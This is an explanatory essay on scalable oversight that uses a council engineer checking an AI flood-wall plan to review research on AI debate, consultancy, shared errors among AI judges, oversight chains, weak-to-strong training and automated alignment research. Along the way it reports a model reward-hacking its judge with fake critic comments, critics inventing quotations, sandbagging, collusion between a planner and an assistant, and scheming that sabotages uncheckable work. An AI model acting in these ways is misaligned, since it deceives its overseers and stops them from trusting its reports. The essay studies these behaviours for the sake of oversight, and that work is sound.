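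The engineer faces both gaps. She doesn't have time to read the inspection records for all 1,024 sections, so for her they are like a text only the debaters have read. But she could read every line of the groundwater simulation and still not know whether it models the clay correctly.

Researchers also need to compare debate with something, either the judge answering without help or consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody argues for the other answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which people who can't tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to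 accept one model's answer is in a similar position. The engineer is also in that position if she hears only from the planner.

Forcing the consultant to lie half the time makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from October 2024, mentions an AI judge that believed consultants about 90% of the time. A judge that does this whether the consultant is right or wrong scores 50% in consultancy. If the consultant could choose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 82%. Some researchers therefore use "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers.

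### Stories that the judge can't read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments with long stories, in which people argued for right and wrong answers to questions about the stories. These debates, which lasted one or two turns, didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates and stronger debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 6,300 tokens, which the judges couldn't read. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter.

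The judge decided when to end the debate. Her score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she assigned to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. Going from 80% to 90% confidence in the right answer was therefore worth about three extra rounds. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing her mind.

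In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled AI to make the first problem rarer and the second more common. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

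Akbir Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had seen no arguments. As the debaters became better at winning, the judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became stronger, because they agreed with stronger consultants more often, including when the consultants were wrong.

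### When the judge can see everything

These gains could come partly from debaters finding the right passages for the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks, using the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of equal or lower ability as judges. When only the debaters had an article, judges did better with debate than when guessing without the article, but no better than when they could read it themselves. On mathematics, science and logic tasks where everyone saw the same material, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

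Debate still beat consultancy on every task, though Kenton, Siegel and colleagues considered that a weak comparison. Letting the AI choose which answer to defend gave a more informative result. In open consultancy, the judge was equally likely to believe the AI whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected slightly more right ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage, because developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely train them to judge debates.

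In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at the skill gap, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. One AI, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued alone.

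| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems each solves alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
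| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gains are measured in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues regard this lower figure as the safer estimate.

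In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap in the programming test. Rebuttals made almost no difference, since judges who saw only the opening arguments reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

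Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic, it did so only 16–31% of the time and otherwise mostly summarised what the debaters had said. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

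In the successful pairings, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, so developers could have used the critic's verdicts instead of the judge's. They would need the judge if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test that, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and hadn't been trained to win. Elasky and colleagues used the correct answers only to score the verdicts, and they didn't use the verdicts to train any model.

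Tests like this are also becoming hard to find. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers reported dropping several problem sets because the answer labels were often wrong, and others because the models already solved nearly every problem.

A weak judge may also struggle to follow an adversarial argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which two AIs try to resolve their differences step by step. With one pair of AIs, this beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse than debate for stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that judges generally do better in debates as they become more capable. But when the AIs cooperate, the judge can be misled if both prefer the same wrong answer.

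### People who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people are more likely to have strong views about than the plot of a science-fiction story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o had access to relevant research and played either both debaters or the consultant, and the judges could question it.

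Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gap between debate and consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, accuracy was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Consultancy was most harmful when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. If an engineer correctly suspects a 38th defective section but discusses it only with the planner, the planner could talk her out of it in the same way.

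*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three statements of up to 100 words. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

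| Experiment with human judges | What the judges lacked | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story that only the debaters had read | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Research that the AIs could consult | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 58% | 49% |

Debate was ahead by about the same amount in each experiment, but guessing would have scored around 50%, so the judges in the last experiment still learned little. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that the type of gap explains this, but the results fit the pattern from the AI judges that debaters help most when they can show the judge a piece of text that settles the question.

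Carro and colleagues also combined several people's judgements by vote, giving more weight to confident members. The groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). The council might therefore do better to have several engineers judge a debate separately and count their votes than to have them discuss it.

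Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people did better than human judges, with 78.5% accuracy after debate. An AI judge that does well on one subject may do badly on another, so developers would have to test it on the kind of question they want it to judge.

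### Rewarding AIs for winning

The AI debaters in all these experiments were ordinary models following instructions, except in a small part of Khan and colleagues' work. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training gives debaters many more chances to find a judge's weaknesses.

In an early test, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. They reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a model to win as a consultant had no such benefit.

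In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less computation. An AI wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then favoured the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, much like a planner that keeps the variant the engineer is most likely to accept. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate. Showing the judge a critique of each solution prevented this loss of accuracy, and choosing the most damaging critiques brought little further benefit. A rebuttal from the solution's author helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

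The largest test so far is from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, writes a short argument against it.
3. A weaker AI judge, which never changes, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
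4. The solution earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critique earns the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge gave increasingly high rewards while the model's accuracy fell.

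With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Keeping accuracy from collapsing matters more than the small difference in peaks, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when a model has reached its peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

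The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solution's author reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. In a similar experiment that year by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

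The DeepMind researchers also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although a similar model easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This is a problem for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a critic can know that a solution is wrong and still be unable to convince the judge. A word limit may make this worse, since some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

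### Debates that end after a few turns

Almost all these AI debates lasted no more than about three turns per side. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can't argue for longer than a couple of turns before their accuracy decays and the debate breaks down. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Irving concluded that experiments don't yet resemble the debates that far more capable systems would have.

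Many of the proofs about debate depend on longer exchanges. The debate that led to section 700 took ten halvings. If each one had a 5% chance of going wrong, all ten would succeed only 60% of the time. For all ten to succeed 99% of the time, each could have at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect play in debates that can be much longer.

When rebuttals add nothing in an experiment, the debaters may be unable to use them well. That result and the success of short debates are equally weak evidence about whether long debates between better models would work. Current models are better suited to the simplest doubly-efficient debate, where the opponent has to make only one objection.

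### From two possible answers to a whole plan

A debate about the list of defective sections would resemble the experiments with hidden stories. The opponent can quote an inspection record, and the engineer can open the record or send a crew to drill. These are good conditions for debate. However, she should read the records herself for the few sections that matter most, since debate did no better than letting the judge read the article.

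For the groundwater forecast, the experiments give the engineer less reason for confidence. The opponent would have to be better than her at recognising a bad forecast, and she would have to be able to check its objections. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both before relying on a debate. The council could give the engineer and the opponent 50 old forecasts with known outcomes and see which identifies more of the bad ones. It could then add false objections to some of the good forecasts and see whether she rejects those objections.

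Human judges reached at most 88% accuracy in these experiments, which still means a wrong verdict in about one debate out of eight. The questions were also much simpler than a plan, because they had an answer key and usually offered two answers, one of which was right. In a debate about a plan, both sides could be wrong. In a November 2026 research note that tested debate on a more realistic task, checking research for tampering, it added little over a single AI judge.

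In a quiz, the debaters also know what counts as a right answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that when people want an AI to serve their own purposes, the debaters have to know what those people value before they can tell which arguments are relevant. An opponent that doesn't know the town cares about ambulances has no reason to mention the hospital road, and a judge who hasn't thought of the road either won't know it was left out.

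## Can the AI that helps with checking be trusted?

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all use AI systems to check another AI, so the engineer has to decide how far to trust those systems too. An assistant capable enough to judge the flood-wall plan may be as hard to check as the planner. She could ask a second assistant to check the first, but then she would need a reason to trust the second.

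This regress stops whenever an assistant reports something she can test, such as rust inside section 700. But if it reports that it found nothing wrong with the groundwater forecast, she can trust that report only as much as she trusts the assistant. (People also tend to rely too much on such reports, as the experiments with AI help showed.) The assistant may have missed the same flaws as the planner, it may never have learned to judge a plan like this one, or it may be deliberately hiding flaws from her.

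### Missing the same flaws

Suppose that each assistant misses 10% of the flaws in repair plans. If two assistants miss flaws independently, only 1% of flaws will get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10% will get past both, and the second assistant adds nothing. The table also shows a case in between, where every assistant misses the same 5% of flaws and misses others independently. All figures are invented.

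| Assistants | Flaws that all miss, if misses are independent | If half of each one's misses are common to all | If all misses are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

To find out how alike real models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

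CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is 14.7/34.7, or about 0.42. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. (The full version uses the probability that a model gives to each option, not just its top choice.)

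Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models were also more like the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

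Using a different company's model as the checker may not help much. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, and paying for each vendor's better model didn't remove the overlap.

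The exam results may exaggerate the problem. If the answer key is wrong, two good models can both lose marks for the same correct answer, and such cases make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model improves. Goel and colleagues also point out that they measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge without an answer key overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. An assistant weaker than the planner might therefore object most to the parts of the plan that only the planner understands.

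The engineer needs to know how often the assistant catches flaws that this planner has overlooked. Suppose the assistant finds 90% of the flaws that council staff plant in old plans, but only 40% of the flaws the planner left in by mistake. The 40% is the better estimate for the flood-wall plan, because any accidental flaw in that plan is also one the planner missed.

### Plans that nobody can try out first

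Developers can train an assistant on culvert repairs that failed, but they can't let towns flood to collect more examples. Nobody has real examples of the plans that worry safety researchers most, in which an AI takes control away from people.

In a discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described how checking with an AI assistant might fail. Suppose people and their assistant can judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans they would reject. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that goes badly only in the long run, and they approve it.

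Christiano asked in reply how the planner had learned to plan years ahead if it had never carried out a plan that long. Perhaps it learned to reason step by step, or picked up methods from short tasks that also work on long ones. Whatever the explanation, he asked why the assistant couldn't improve in the same way. In the simple scheme they were discussing, the planner and the assistant are two outputs of a single model and learn from the same data. If the planner runs a calculation, the assistant sees the result too. People reward the planner for good plans and the assistant for accurate answers about what plans will do.

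Alfour suggested that the planner would learn by trying things in the world, for example by testing ten techniques it found online until one worked. Christiano answered that the assistant could use the results of those trials just as well. Alfour still worried that the planner would come to rely on outside tools, notes and other AI systems. Much of the thinking would happen outside the model, where neither the planner nor the assistant would fully understand it. Christiano thought this mostly moved the problem elsewhere, because people would also judge the planner on whether it used such tools safely.

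His question is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the planner will improve and the assistant won't, but it doesn't show that the assistant will report what the model knows. Christiano himself said his work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the assistant's answers don't use that understanding, as in the earlier stolen diamond example.

Using one model for both jobs also makes shared mistakes more likely. If the council chooses a separate assistant to avoid this, that assistant may not know everything the planner knows. The engineer could measure the gap by testing both on old excavations with recorded results, some lasting a week and others fourteen weeks. If the assistant's accuracy falls much faster than the planner's as the excavations get longer, its success on short ones is a poor reason to trust it with this one.

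### When both want something else

Christiano distinguished two ways training with assistants could fail. People might still be unable to recognise bad plans, or the planner might behave well in training and then pursue its own aims later. Assistants are meant to solve the first problem, but they can make the second harder to notice if their aims are similar to the planner's.

Suppose training gives the planner the goal of getting its plans approved, whatever happens to the wall. If the developers train the assistant in a similar way, it may end up with the same goal, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about section 700. The two AIs wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could work out on its own that keeping quiet would help get the plan approved. A good test record wouldn't rule this out, because an assistant that expects people to check its answers does best by being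 accurate, whether or not it is honest. Ten more assistants trained the same way might all keep quiet for the same reason.

However, two AIs can both have unwanted aims without having the same ones. An assistant whose only aim is to find flaws would expose the planner, and debate is meant to create that kind of rivalry. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the non-profit AI lab Transluce, argues that assistants can be much smaller than the models they oversee, and so less likely to develop strange behaviour. The engineer can't work out from either argument how likely her assistant is to side with the planner. She can still use any objection she can test, but she should give little weight to the assistant reporting no flaws when both AIs might gain from her mistake.

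### A chain of slightly stronger overseers

The engineer could start with a weak model that she has tested thoroughly, use it to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would hold. They treated each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that is trying to get past it, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

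1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

A model that is generally more capable isn't always better at overseeing. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off. In noughts and crosses, for example, skill levels off at perfect play, because two perfect players always draw. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

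They had models play four games, then used the results to predict how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden behaviour that the other AI has added to a program | 10.0% |
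| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These predictions already assume the best number of steps for each game. The prediction for Debate is much better than the others, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by tossing a coin.

More steps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, that the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer, and that both sides improve at the game point for point with general ability. These figures are invented, but the formula gives the following results:

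| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. For a four-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, the overseer would have to be about 1,040 points ahead of its opponent in every game. If overseers had no advantage over equally capable opponents, a single step would be best, because extra steps would add more risk of failure than they removed.

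The real chance could be higher or lower. The researchers told the models to play the villain, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. An overseer who misses something once may be able to catch it later. But Engels and colleagues multiply the chances for each step as if the steps were independent, and they acknowledge that errors could carry over from one step to the next. If every model in the chain overlooks the same type of flaw, adding more models won't reveal it.

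The engineer could rely on a chain only if she knew how well each overseer checked the model directly above it on tasks with known answers. She can run the first of these tests herself. She couldn't tell from the last assistant's good record alone whether an earlier one had let a problem through.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

The engineer could also use her own imperfect verdicts to train an assistant, and hope that it becomes a better judge than she is. OpenAI tested this idea with a weak model in place of the person. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proceeded as follows:

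1. They trained a weak model on correct answers and measured its accuracy.
2. They used the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, to train a strong model.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.
4. They calculated how much of the gap between the weak model and the well-trained strong model the student had closed. If those two scored 60% and 90%, a student scoring 75% would have closed half the gap.

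A model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the far stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, this typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when the researchers also trained GPT-4 to make confident predictions. The methods worked much less well for training a reward model, which is closer to what the engineer needs.

A student can outperform the teacher it is copying. One explanation, which *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises, is that the student can't learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that even a student of the same kind as its teacher may be unable to copy it exactly from a limited number of examples. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that, for a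 simple type of network, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to about a quarter of what it was. Under other conditions, they found less improvement or none.

In tests with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues also found that the student gained more from training on tasks where its mistakes were less like its supervisor's. On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%.

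An assistant is more likely to copy an engineer's consistent mistake, such as always trusting one type of sensor, than the engineer's random slips. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be very good at predicting people's behaviour, which could make them more likely to copy people's mistakes. They also pointed out that their strong models had already read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out.

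Later methods have closed more of the gap, though not reliably. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported results from a team of AI agents that developed methods for two small models. On a test of which chatbot replies people prefer, the agents' best method closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best earlier method that the researchers had tuned by hand. It also worked on mathematics and code, but another of the agents' methods worked only on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

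Researchers can calculate these percentages only because they have the correct answers. The engineer has none for the groundwater forecast, so she couldn't tell whether her assistant had closed 97% of the gap or 23%. She would have to find out which mistakes she makes consistently, because the assistant is most likely to copy those.

### Training on experiments that anyone can rerun

Steinhardt proposes training assistants specifically for oversight, on questions that experiments can answer. He argues that general-purpose chatbots will become superhuman at overseeing AI only when AI is superhuman in general, which would be too late. Many questions about an AI model are hard to answer, but their answers are easy to check. For example, finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take a long search, but anyone can then send the request and inspect the code. AI models also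 produce huge amounts of data for these oversight assistants to learn from. In earlier work, Steinhardt and his colleagues trained a small model to explain what makes individual units in a neural network respond, and it did this better than the much larger GPT-4.

In July 2026 he published a detailed plan, Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, in which short computer programs run experiments on the model under study. One program tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly:

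1. It takes a description of a type of task, and another AI writes 20 tasks that fit it.
2. The model under study attempts each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. An AI judge rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower when the label was present.

Running the program on many descriptions produces examples that train the assistant to work backwards from a result. Someone can then ask the assistant which types of task would produce a large drop, and run the program to check its answers. Transluce intends to create about 100,000 programs, many based on experiments in published papers, and run each on about 10,000 inputs. It plans to start with a few types of experiment and small models, then expand if the results are good.

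The engineer could use this approach to test whether the planner is less careful when it expects nobody to check. A program could give the planner records from old walls with known defects, tell it in half the cases that crews will drill, and compare how many defects it leaves out. If the assistant finds a type of wall where the planner leaves out more defects when it expects no drilling, she can rerun the test. She doesn't have to trust the assistant, but she has to understand what the program measures. Steinhardt writes that the training data can never be "wrong" because it comes from running the code, but this guarantees only that the recorded result is what the program produced. The sandbagging program, for example, would still give a misleading result if its AI judge misjudged the replies.

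If the assistant finds no such cases, she again needs to know how well it searches. She could ask the developers to train several copies of the planner to leave out defects under particular conditions, then see how many of those conditions the assistant discovers. The results would be weaker evidence about a planner that had learned to recognise such tests. In an online discussion of Steinhardt's argument, a commenter worried that a capable model could learn to deceive even an assistant that was superhuman at grading its outputs, particularly if developers also used the assistant's verdicts for training. If developers used the assistant only for audits, the model would have fewer chances to learn what the assistant misses, but they would lose its help in training.

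## Can people check AI-written plans for making AI safe?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers hope that AI will do most of this work, because people may be too slow to finish it before AI becomes much more capable than they are. AI systems would suggest methods, run experiments and write up the results, and people would decide which results to trust. If people wrongly approve a plan for controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are at almost everything, they may not get a second attempt, whereas a council that wrongly approves a flood-wall plan can at least rebuild the wall after the flood.

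### An AI good enough to help

In 2022, Leike proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. People would first build an AI that is good at alignment research and safe enough to use. It would then help them work out the rest, including how to align a superintelligence.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith says such an AI must safely do all the thinking that alignment research involves, at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is a better target than superintelligence. It can't be harder to build, so anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could build this first and use its help. People might also be able to build it even if they could never align a superintelligence by themselves. Carlsmith expects AI to be able to do this research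 in time, because an AI that could take control from people could probably do alignment research too.

People would still have to recognise good research when the AI produced it. OpenAI, where Leike then worked, said in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. Yudkowsky disagreed in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI might propose a way to align a superintelligence and correctly predict how the system will behave while it is still too weak to hurt anyone. When people then make the system stronger, their safety will depend for the first time on whether the proposal works.

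He also pointed out that people interested in AI risk had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Christiano, and couldn't settle who was right even though both were human and, he thought, honest. An AI's proposal might be harder to judge because the AI could be lying.

That history is good evidence about broad questions, such as how hard alignment is, but weaker evidence about narrower ones, such as whether a training method makes a model lie less often. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much of alignment research consists of testable questions.

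### What the verifier would look at

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. The table applies his division to alignment, with examples added for illustration:

| Kind of research | Example | What a verifier can look at | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Find a training method that gets a strong model to learn more from a weak teacher | The score, and whether the researchers measured it fairly | Whether the score matters for the systems people worry about |
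| "Normal science" | Find out whether a lie detector built for one model works on another | The data, a repeat of the experiment, new predictions, any mathematics | Whether the result holds for models that nobody has built yet |
| "Conceptual research" | Work out whether a superintelligence would find a way round every such detector | The argument and the objections to it | Often the answer itself |

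Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Their record is worse in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they have to rely mainly on "just thinking about it". He doubts AI assistants can always make up for this. For example, he thinks it would be hard for ordinary crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI help.

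He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the checking of the rest. AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate, on methods for reading a model's internal activity, and on how models trained on checkable tasks behave on uncheckable ones. This could help a great deal, but experiments on oversight need questions with known answers, so someone still has to make the conceptual argument that a method that works on those questions will work on questions without known answers.

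Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that companies face similar problems whenever they automate work that is hard to evaluate. They have a financial reason to solve these problems, and until they do, the problems may also slow work on more capable AI. But the solutions could come too late, and mistakes in most other fields do less harm than mistakes in AI safety.

All this assumes that the AI isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming AI could do honest work where people can check it, but sabotage the work they can't check. It could also withhold its best ideas, which people couldn't discover just by reading the research it hands over. Carlsmith calls getting good alignment research out of such an AI "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong ways of checking the research itself.

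### How research without sabotage could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail disastrously even if no AI is scheming. They worked at the UK's AI Security Institute when they wrote the paper. They imagine a series of AI agents, each slightly more capable than the last. People and the current agent study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, people start using the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

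Nobody can measure the next agent's alignment directly, because that would mean putting it in a position to cause serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real agent. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that people are systematically flawed at it.

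Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. The new agent passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

But suppose that all ten tests depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming agent would pass every test in that case, the chance that this agent is scheming is about 1 in 41. More papers that relied on the same theory would hardly lower that chance. A reader who treated the results as independent would underestimate the danger a hundredfold, even if every paper reported its results correctly.

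Science usually recovers from errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The error lasted for decades but did little harm. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe and start using it, it may do harm before they discover their mistake.

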